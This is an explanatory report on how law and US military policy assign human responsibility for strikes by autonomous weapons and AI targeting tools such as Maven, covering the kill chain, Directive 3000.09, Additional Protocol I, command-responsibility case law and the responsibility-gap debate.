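# Human command responsibility for lethal force by autonomous and AI-assisted weapons: what laws and policies require

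## Who takes part in a strike, and what part can a machine decide?

In a military strike, analysts find the target, a lawyer advises on whether the attack would be lawful, a commander approves it, and a crew or an operator carries it out. Software now does part of each of these jobs, and some weapons can find and attack a target after launch with no further human action. Laws and military policies still treat the strike as a human act for which people must answer. The phrase "human command responsibility" comes from the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bill in the US Congress, where it means that identified people authorise, supervise and terminate a use of force. How much such a rule would change depends on what people and machines each do in a strike today.

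### The steps of a strike

The "kill chain" is soldiers' term for the sequence from finding a target to checking the damage. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), the US doctrine for targeting across the armed services, divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Pentagon approved a revised doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. Amoussou (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, writes that under the new doctrine, AI could start some steps under a human supervisor, whereas existing procedure has a person initiate each action. This section describes the 2018 division of labour alongside the software of 2026.

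Much of the work happens before the chain begins. In deliberate targeting, staff build a file on each known target. The joint force commander, who is in charge of the whole operation, approves, amends or rejects a ranked list of targets. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, and leaves less time for each step.

**Find.** Intelligence analysts look for signs of a target in drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and reports. Software now does much of this work. The main US tool is the Maven Smart System, built mainly by the data company Palantir. Its computer-vision models scan live video and put a yellow box around each potential target, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in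 the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Such software is appealing because there are so many images to review. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

**Fix and track.** The analysts must then establish what the object is and exactly where. Sensors follow it until the attack has had its effect, and if they lose it, the analysts have to identify and locate it again. Maven puts the sensor feeds on one map. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also search thousands of earlier detections for patterns over time.

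**Target.** At this step the commander, or an officer with delegated authority, decides whether to strike. Operations staff check that the target meets the commander's guidance, that it is not on the no-strike list, and that an attack would comply with the law and with the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. Staff also match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians. A legal adviser, in US forces a staff judge advocate, advises them. If the expected civilian harm passes a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the president. Software helps at this step too. Maven proposes and ranks aircraft and other assets for the strike, and users compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists collateral damage estimates among the tasks that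 AI tools perform or assist. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, describes reports that the Pentagon has used AI in Iran to evaluate whether a strike is legal.

The legal check applies three rules of the law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law). Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

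Software can help answer the factual questions in these rules, such as whether an object is a rocket launcher or how many people live near it, but whether a number of deaths is excessive is not a purely factual question. When a strike may harm civilians, the 2018 doctrine bars commanders from deciding whether to authorise it "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". Governments also disagree about what to do when the facts are in doubt. Under NATO targeting doctrine, an object normally in civilian use is presumed not to be contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, on the ground that customary law contains no such presumption. Two allies with the same uncertain output from a classifier could therefore start from different legal positions.

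In the **engage** step, the order goes to a pilot, a missile crew or a drone operator. Checks on the target's identity continue during the attack. A Maven user can order the strike from the same interface where the target first appeared. The weapon's guidance may handle the final approach.

**Assess.** Analysts judge whether the weapon hit the target and what damage it did, and they may recommend another strike. AI tools help with this too.

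A single aircraft with a camera and a missile could already carry out the whole chain, and the 2018 doctrine accepts a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process" when it does. Maven similarly shortens the process for an entire headquarters. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which an Army corps used Maven to match the best-known targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. The corps did this with about 20 people in its cell, while the earlier cell could draw on more than 2,000 staff.

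### Weapons that select targets and software that recommends them

The terms used in this debate depend on who selects the target. The standard American definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

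An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An engagement is one use of force against a target or group of targets. The idea is older than current AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* in the law and policy journal Just Security. A person decides to launch the Harpy, which then detects enemy radar transmitters and selects one to destroy.

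An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones roughly this way, with an operator who watches and can intervene.

A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has already selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but "any tank of this model" does not. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American drone that dives into its target and explodes, fit this description. A person flew the drone for most of the mission and chose the target, which the drone could then pursue even if it lost its data link.

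A *targeting decision-support system* finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve, and is not itself a weapon. Maven is the leading example.

The same weapon can move between these categories depending on how it is used. Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius drone identifies a potential target, the operator still makes the final call on whether to attack. If units use it that way, a drone that could run as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon is in practice semi-autonomous. Outsiders may struggle to tell the difference afterwards. After a 2021 UN report on the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya, some analysts concluded that the drones had attacked autonomously, but the manufacturer disputed this. To determine whether a person or a machine selected a target, an investigator needs to know the weapon's mode and the orders governing its use,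 which the wreckage alone is unlikely to show.

The distinction between recommending targets and attacking them also mattered in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose AI model Claude has supplied Maven's language functions. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The research service adds that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. On that account, neither restriction applied to Claude's use in Maven, where people still approved the targets.

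### In the loop, on the loop

Public debate mostly uses looser terms. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only what a person has selected, which corresponds to the semi-autonomous category. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, no one selects targets or supervises the weapon once it is active. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, although officials often say it does.

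These terms describe where a person sits in the process, but they are a poor guide to how much that person decides. Suppose a model detects 400 vehicles in a day of video, labels 60 of them as missile launchers and ranks those 60, and an officer then has one minute to review each of the top 20. The officer approves every strike and is in the loop by any definition. But the software has already excluded 340 vehicles from human review, labeled the other 60, perhaps wrongly, and set their order. Most of what the officer knows about each vehicle also comes from that software, so the officer can refuse a strike but has little basis for doing so.

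A commander might instead study a stretch of sea, confirm that only enemy warships are in it, and launch an autonomous weapon with tight limits on area and time. Nobody is in the loop at the moment of attack, but the commander has arguably decided more than the officer with the list of 20. The directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", can allow this. The Congressional Research Service reads it as requiring human judgment about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

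It is hard to establish how close real operations come to the officer with one minute. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Schogol (2026) reports in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, swore in a court declaration that forces had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. Neither figure shows how long anyone spent approving a strike, since many teams work in parallel and planners had presumably prepared a good share of the targets before the war.

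Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions, while AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, RTÉ reported. But witnesses before Congress warned in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

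Commanders have a decent argument that the older way of making these decisions was not especially careful. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Schogol that his forces often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. A person who sees only a fraction of the evidence may not be deciding any more than one who chooses from a machine's shortlist. CSIS goes further and maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence for that is thin because it gives figures for speed, output and staffing and no error rates.

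David Deptula, the retired general who planned the main air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. It is reasonable to want that distinction, but the case of the officer with the 20 targets could fall on either side of it. Existing law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences but places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain AI may be used, according to an ABC 17 News report on the Pentagon's use of AI.

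### Four kinds of responsibility

A statement that someone is "responsible" for a strike can mean at least four things, each with its own test and its own consequences.

Under *state responsibility*, a country whose forces break the law of armed conflict must stop the violation and make reparation, even if no individual soldier is proven guilty.

*Individual criminal liability* covers a person's own acts, such as firing on people the shooter knows to be civilians, or ordering someone else to do it. Prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) objects that this fits autonomous weapons badly, because an operator who chose only a category of target may have had no intention towards the people the weapon killed.

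*Command responsibility*, in the strict legal sense, makes a superior liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates.

*Administrative discipline* is a penalty that an armed force imposes on its own members for poor performance, such as a reprimand, removal from command or a lost promotion. It does not require a crime.

A single strike can give rise to some of the four kinds of responsibility and not others. Suppose a missile kills families in a building that an old database entry lists as a barracks. The state may owe reparation if its forces skipped feasible checks. The officer who approved the strike honestly believed the building was a barracks, so a war crimes charge would probably fail. If no subordinate committed a crime, command responsibility does not apply. Whoever should have checked the age of the entry could still be reprimanded. Human command responsibility,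 as the bill in Congress uses the term, is separate from all four because it concerns who must authorise and supervise the force at the time, not who answers for it afterwards.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

The US used AI-assisted targeting on a large scale in its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). In Ukraine, autonomous drones had by then killed soldiers, and in July one killed three civilians. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the label on 25 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). By then a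 Senate committee had written limits on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill, which Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) traced to the government's dispute with Anthropic.

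## What does existing law require of a commander, and does it reach a machine's choice?

Governments adopted the main treaty rules on attacks in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, with human attackers and human subordinates in mind. Some of the rules address whoever plans or decides on an attack, and these apply fairly well to autonomous weapons. Others hold commanders responsible for what their troops do, and these apply poorly because a machine is not one of the troops.

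### Duties before and during an attack

Article 57 of the protocol is the treaty source of the rule of precaution. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and forbids them to launch a disproportionate attack. The duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack is not limited to planners, so it can apply to a pilot or drone operator who had no part in choosing the target.

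States disagree about how far down the ranks the planning duties reach. Some parties to the protocol declared that certain precautions apply only from a certain level of command upward. A speaker at a roundtable of IIHL (2021), the humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, argued instead that the duty falls on anyone with the authority and practical ability to take the precaution. On the speaker's reading, an analyst with the power to remove a mislabelled building from Maven's list has a legal duty to do so, even though a general approves the list.

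The United States has not ratified the protocol. *Command Responsibility* (2021) notes that the country still supports many of the provisions because they match longstanding American practice or customary law, which generally applies to states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

The planner of an ordinary strike can check one building at one time. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit or when, so it is less obvious what to verify. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), addresses this in detail. It starts from the premise that people must judge whether an attack is lawful. They can do so only before activating an autonomous weapon, because it then attacks without further human action. The ICRC therefore treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation.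 At that point, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active, allowing for any relevant change that is reasonably foreseeable. The law on landmines already works partly this way, since several duties apply when soldiers lay a mine rather than when something sets it off.

A commander can meet this demanding test only by limiting what the weapon might do. A warship is a military objective by nature and will still be one an hour after launch. But a house that fighters use as a command post is a military objective only under particular conditions, and a soldier may surrender between the launch and the strike. The ICRC therefore considers it difficult, if not impossible, to use autonomous weapons lawfully against people or against objects that are not military by nature. It would class a weapon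 as inherently indiscriminate if users cannot understand, predict or explain its output, and it compares using such a weapon to blind firing.

The American position leaves room for more uncertainty. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) list among the uses of autonomy a weapon that selects and engages specific targets that the commander "did not know of" when it was activated. In a later submission to the UN, the United States described this reliance on the weapon to select and engage targets as the most important issue that autonomy poses. Some military lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it, so a weapon might one day do it just as well. The article does not mention human judgement at the moment of attack, but "those who plan or decide" most naturally means people. Even the US government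 accepts that the duties fall on people, so the open question is how much those people must foresee.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the fault lies in the weapon or in its use. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes the objection that the weapons' technical character prevents them from satisfying distinction, however careful the commander is. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, cites the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein for the contrary principle that indiscriminate use of a weapon in one engagement does not make the weapon itself unlawful. Every use of an unlawful weapon breaks the law, but if only some uses are unlawful, an investigator has to establish what the commander knew about the target area at the time.

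### When a commander answers for subordinates

Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol cover commanders who may have had no part in an attack. Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent breaches of the law by members of the armed forces under their command and by "other persons under their control". Commanders must also suppress and report any breaches, and make sure their troops know the rules. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of responsibility if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not do everything they feasibly could to stop or punish it.

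This form of command responsibility is liability for an omission, which the ICRC compares to killing someone by withholding food. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* says that under customary law the rule applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. A commander's duties also go beyond criminal law. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* notes that a commander can violate the law of armed conflict through conduct that does not meet the International Criminal Court's definition of a war crime.

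The modern doctrine of command responsibility began with General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. His troops killed civilians on an enormous scale while American attacks were disrupting his communications. A US military commission sentenced him to death for failing to control them, although the charge did not allege that he ordered the killings or knew about them. The US Supreme Court let the sentence stand in 1946 and held that commanders must take appropriate measures within their power to protect civilians and prisoners. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, largely because the charge did not allege that Yamashita knew. Lawyers still disagree about whether he was executed for crimes he could not have prevented, or whether the commission inferred that he must have known because the atrocities were so widespread.

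The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia defined the doctrine more precisely in the Čelebići case, which concerned a prison camp in Bosnia where guards murdered and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. The trial judges held in 1998 that the prosecution must prove that the accused was the perpetrators' superior, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish the perpetrators. A superior is someone with *effective control* over the perpetrators, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes, whatever the person's formal title. The tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated Bosnian forces in the area but lacked authority over the guards.

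Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), restates these elements. Forces under the commander's effective control must have committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly. The commander must have known, or in the circumstances "should have known", that the forces were committing such crimes or were about to. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them for prosecution.

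The wording on knowledge affects when a commander is liable. The negotiators of the 1977 protocol considered "should have known" and dropped it. The Čelebići appeal judges later held that a superior has reason to know only when some warning information is available to them, even if they never read it, and that neglecting to seek information is not enough. The Rome Statute restored the wider phrase, and an ICC pre-trial chamber read it in 2009 as a form of negligence. An unopened report of abuses on a general's desk could count against the general under either test, but a general who never asked for reports could more easily be liable under the Rome wording. The test is narrower for civilian superiors, such as intelligence officials, who must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, according to the text in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship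 (military)*.

The ICC's leading case on what a commander must do involved Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia fought in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. Trial judges convicted him in 2016 over murders, rapes and pillaging by his troops, finding that the inquiries he had set up were inadequate. In ICC (2018), the Appeals Chamber reversed the conviction by three votes to two. The majority held that Article 28 "is not a form of strict liability" and that a commander need not take every conceivable measure. A commander may weigh the advantages and disadvantages of a measure, including its effect on military operations, and may choose the least disruptive one that can reasonably be expected to work. Judges must identify concretely what the commander should have done, without relying on hindsight. The majority added that the trial judges had paid too little attention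 to the difficulties Bemba faced as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country.

Both dissenters wrote in a separate ICC (2018) opinion that they would have confirmed the conviction. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* objects that the trial judges did consider Bemba's location several times, and that the majority did not clearly justify its criticism of them. An expert contribution to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues more broadly that the ruling erodes the foundations of command responsibility. These objections have some force, but the majority's ruling is the court's judgment, and lawyers for a commander who was far from a strike would rely on it.

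National law covers command responsibility less evenly than the treaty does. The Case Matrix Network's *Command Responsibility* counted at least 16 of the 123 ICC member states that had enacted all or many of the requirements of Article 28(a), and at least 50 other states that had some provision for punishing commanders.

### What American law adds

The United States has not joined the ICC, and its Uniform Code of Military Justice has no general article on command responsibility, so prosecutors rely on the Code's ordinary offences. Article 77 treats as a principal anyone who commits an offence, aids or commands it, or causes an act that would be an offence if they performed it directly. Article 92 covers dereliction of duty, which requires that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency.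 According to *The Standard Defined*, a commander who knows of offences and acquiesces in them can bear responsibility ranging from that of a principal down to dereliction.

American courts have not always held their own officers to the standard under which Yamashita was hanged. At the 1971 court-martial of Captain Ernest Medina over the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the judge told the panel it could convict Medina only if it found that he actually knew his men were killing civilians. The panel acquitted him. Congress later wrote a "should have known" test into the law on military commissions, but those commissions try foreign enemy fighters, not American officers.

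Under Article 77, a person who "causes an act" can be a principal even if nobody else has committed a crime, so a commander who sends a drone to kill surrendering soldiers could not escape liability by arguing that the drone fired. The prosecution would still have to prove the commander's own intent. Dereliction does not require proof of intent, so it is the easiest American charge to apply to a careless launch. The duty can come from a regulation, an order or custom, among other sources. Danzin's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons* reproduces a likely one from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. But dereliction through simple neglect carries at most three months' confinement unless someone dies or suffers grievous injury, in which case the maximum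 is higher, and a conviction for it is far less serious than one for a war crime.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which gives its personnel authoritative legal guidance, treats distinction and proportionality as binding on people, not weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense explains this view in a paper the United States submitted to UN talks in Geneva in 2017. The paper argues that the law has never required a homing missile to determine whether its target is a military objective. The law requires people to use the missile in a discriminate and proportionate way, and the same holds when a weapon selects the target. Designers and testers who engage in wrongdoing could also face liability, at least under domestic law.

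This approach has limits, according to the same paper: "Mere accidents or equipment malfunctions are not violations of the law of war", even when they kill civilians. Where nobody intended a wrong, the paper says the law gives no simple answer on the standard of care. Judges must assess commanders on the information they had at the time and consider whether they acted in good faith. That reasonably protects a commander who relied on a thorough test programme, but it may also protect one who relied on a poor programme without knowing how poor it was.

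American policy has since become stricter on one point. In 2023, the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced a revision that describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This duty is hard to reconcile with the American reservation to NATO's presumption about civilian objects. If an officer has only an uncertain classifier output, the new text favours holding fire, although how strongly the information must indicate a military target is still open to argument.

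At the UN talks in March 2026, US delegates rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). In the American view, as the paper describes it, commanders, operators and those who design or approve the systems are accountable. When responsibility is spread over so many people, each of them could be found to have acted reasonably.

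### A subordinate that cannot commit a crime

Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone over a valley for two hours to destroy mobile rocket launchers, and the drone destroys a bus full of civilians.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, so a commander's control over a drone that does something terrible is not enough. Article 87 refers to "persons", and although Article 28 uses the looser word "forces", those forces must have committed a crime. A drone cannot commit one because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. A commander also cannot punish a drone or refer it to a prosecutor. Even if a court extended the doctrine to drones, the commander might have had no way to stop the drone after launch, and the Bemba appeal judges held that a court cannot blame commanders for failing to do what they had no power to do.

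The usual reply is that the doctrine is unnecessary here because the commander launched the weapon and is directly responsible for the attack. The US paper of 2017 makes this argument, saying that people who use autonomous weapons to target civilians may be responsible for doing so. This seems right for deliberate crimes. A commander who programs the drone to attack buses has committed a war crime. The commander in the valley, however, wanted to hit rocket launchers. At the ICC, the crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to direct the attack at them. The crime of launching a disproportionate attack requires knowledge that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive, and this commander expected none.

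Recklessness might close part of that gap. The protocol makes attacks on civilians a grave breach if they are committed "wilfully", and the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case that this word covers recklessness but not negligence. If test reports showed that the drone confused buses with launchers, and the commander read them and still sent it over a busy road, a prosecutor would have a serious case before a court that followed Galić. A case at the ICC would be harder, because its general rule on intent requires awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and its judges have mostly read this to exclude recklessness. Recklessness also requires knowingly taking an unjustified risk. If the drone failed because of a combination of dust, shadow and paint that no test had covered, the commander was not aware of that risk and so was not reckless.

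The law is less clear about a risk that the commander knows only as a statistic. Suppose tests show that the drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a launcher in one engagement out of 500. In any single engagement, the commander can reasonably expect it to identify the target correctly. Over 2,000 engagements, however, it would make four such errors on average, and the chance of at least one is about 98 per cent. The officer who authorises the whole campaign is therefore nearly certain that civilians will come under attack, but does not know where. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack, and a court that followed this approach would consider a risk of 0.2 per cent each time. A court that added up the risks would have to explain why the same reasoning did not condemn artillery officers, who also know that some of their shells will go astray.

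Recklessness becomes even harder to establish as the weapons improve. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany, 2025) describes proponents' argument that autonomous weapons could outperform human-operated ones and cause less harm to civilians. If they are right, launching such a weapon may have been the most careful choice available, and the remaining errors will be the hardest to blame on anyone.

A broader reply is that the commander has a duty to supervise, which can cover equipment as well as people. *Command Responsibility* draws on this idea when it proposes the doctrine as a model for defining "meaningful human control". A commander must train troops, watch for signs of trouble and intervene, and one could require much the same for weapons. Existing law already contains parts of such a duty. Article 57 requires forces to cancel an attack when the error becomes apparent, and the US paper accepts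 that it may be feasible to monitor a weapon and stop it if it malfunctions. An operator who saw the bus on the screen, had time to abort and did nothing could therefore be investigated.

A failure to supervise is not necessarily a crime. Additional Protocol I does not list failure to take the precautions in Article 57 as a grave breach, so a careless commander may break the law of armed conflict without committing a war crime. American military law can treat some of these failures as dereliction of duty. Supervision also depends on a working data link, and one reason to want autonomous weapons is that an enemy can jam that link. Even a diligent operator may let a mistaken attack continue if the drone's camera shows the same misleading shape that fooled the software.

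When an officer uses a targeting decision-support system, there is a human subordinate, but there may still be no crime for a superior to answer for. An officer who honestly believed the software's label is in the same position as the one who trusted the old database entry about the barracks. A prosecutor could ask whether the officer checked the target as far as was feasible, or whether a superior set a pace that made checking impossible. Skipping feasible checks or setting such a pace would be a failure under Article 57, but neither would prove an intention to kill civilians.

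### The responsibility gap and its critics

Philosophers had identified the difficulty before such weapons were common. Andreas Matthias's 2004 article *The Responsibility Gap* introduced the term for learning machines in general. Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing what it will do and being able to make it do otherwise. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its behaviour after it leaves the manufacturer, so neither manufacturer nor operator has that control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

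This argument is narrower than its later use suggests. If a developer freezes the model before delivery, the weapon can still surprise its users, but the developer can at least test the version they will use. The argument is strongest for the weapons that the ICRC singles out, those whose functioning can change after an attack begins.

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender, and asked who might be to blame. The programmers may have warned that the system could make unexpected choices. The commander did not order this attack, and the more autonomous the weapon, the less its behaviour follows from the commander's orders. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for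 the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical. His conclusion depends heavily on the machine having real autonomy. If a drone only matches shapes against a target profile, a bad result is much easier to trace to whoever wrote the profile or chose the area.

In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made a legal case for banning fully autonomous weapons. They argued that a robot cannot form criminal intent, that commanders would escape liability unless they meant to cause the harm or could have foreseen and prevented it, and that military immunity and the cost of litigation would block most civil claims against governments and manufacturers. They considered no-fault compensation inadequate because it would pay victims without establishing that anyone did wrong.

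In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller dispute that someone must be to blame for every death that looks wrongful. They argue that the central moral question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, as with other dangerous technology. Engineers build bridges to a specified tolerance, and if a bridge within tolerance fails in a freak storm, there may be nobody to blame and no moral scandal. Simpson and Müller say regulators should likewise set a tolerance for autonomous weapons and hold people responsible for exceeding it. The American statement about malfunctions is similar in spirit, as a shell with a faulty fuse can kill civilians without its crew having committed a crime.

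The comparison partly holds, but the people who cross a bridge generally benefit from it, while the passengers on the bus get little or nothing from the drone. Autonomous weapons also have no public error tolerance that an outsider could check, so it is difficult to tell whether an error was an acceptable residual one or came from a weapon that no one should have fielded.

Rebecca Crootof accepts that individual criminal law will leave some harm without a guilty person, and looks to state responsibility instead. Under existing law, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation. SIPRI (2022), a study by the Stockholm peace research institute, examines both conditions for autonomous weapons. Attribution is rarely difficult for a strike by regular forces, since Article 91 of the protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members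 of its armed forces. Breach is harder to establish because Article 57 requires only the precautions that are feasible. A state that tested the drone well and restricted it sensibly may not have breached any obligation when the drone hit the bus.

Crootof's *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) proposed that states should be liable for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. The model is civil law on dangerous activities, where a company that stores explosives pays for the damage when they go off, however careful it was. The state chooses to field the weapon, gains the military benefit and is in the best position to improve the weapon, so it should bear the cost of the weapon's errors. However, the proposal still required a violation, and the American view of malfunctions would let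 a state deny that there was one. Crootof's *War Torts* (2022) extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts as well as unlawful ones, and to war in general.

On that wider version, the families of the people on the bus would have to prove only that the state's drone killed their relatives, not what the commander knew, whether the operator could have intervened or why the software failed. No criminal doctrine offers them anything comparable after an unforeseen error. The obstacle is political, since states would have to accept the liability and provide somewhere to bring the claims, and the United States currently opposes new binding rules on these weapons. State liability would also not change the commander's own legal position, and a government could pay for every mistaken strike without examining whether the officer who launched the drone had taken reasonable care.

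## What does US military policy require now?

Under American military law, a careless launch can be dereliction only if the officer had a duty to take care. Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed source of such duties for autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported that the new version added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to help weapon programmes through the rules, but no major new limits on what they could build.

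The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. The directive aims to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that lead to an "unintended engagement". That term covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, and civilian harm beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The drone attack on the bus in the valley would count as an unintended engagement.

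### A standard for the weapon's design

Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that leave the people who command and operate them room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The rule concerns what the weapon lets people do, so a weapon still meets the standard if a commander has maps, test reports and an hour to study them but launches without reading them. Any fault then lies in how the commander used the weapon.

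Engineers can test some of the more specific requirements. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. If an enemy has jammed the data link, the weapon can only break off. The controls must show trained operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

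These rules would stop a drone that strayed out of the valley, but they would not have saved the passengers on the bus, because that drone was still within its set area and time. Preventing a mistaken identification depends on the weapon's reliability, about which the directive is vague. It calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which it distinguishes from the lowest possible risk. It also makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Such thresholds resemble the tolerance that Simpson and Müller wanted regulators to set, but the directive gives no figure, so a drone that makes one error in 500 engagements could pass or fail.

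### The duty of care in use

The people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must use "appropriate care" and follow applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. "Appropriate care" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate levels of human judgment", so an officer accused of failing to use it would have considerable scope to dispute the accusation.

Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run operations in a region or a field such as special operations, have duties that are easier to apply. They must use each weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing, operator training and approval. If engineers tested a drone only over open desert and a commander sends it into a city, an investigator can compare the test reports with the orders. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgement and to understand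 the weapon's limits.

But the directive does not require anyone to name the person accountable for a particular strike. In the bus example, senior officials approved the type of drone, a military service certified the operator, a commander chose the valley, and the operator launched the drone. Each had duties under the policy, but the directive does not specify how they share responsibility for the result, and it sets no penalties of its own.

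A Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS in June 2026 that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The chain of command runs from the operator up to the president, so the statement does not identify which person is responsible. The official also repeated the common but mistaken claim that the directive keeps a human operator in the loop.

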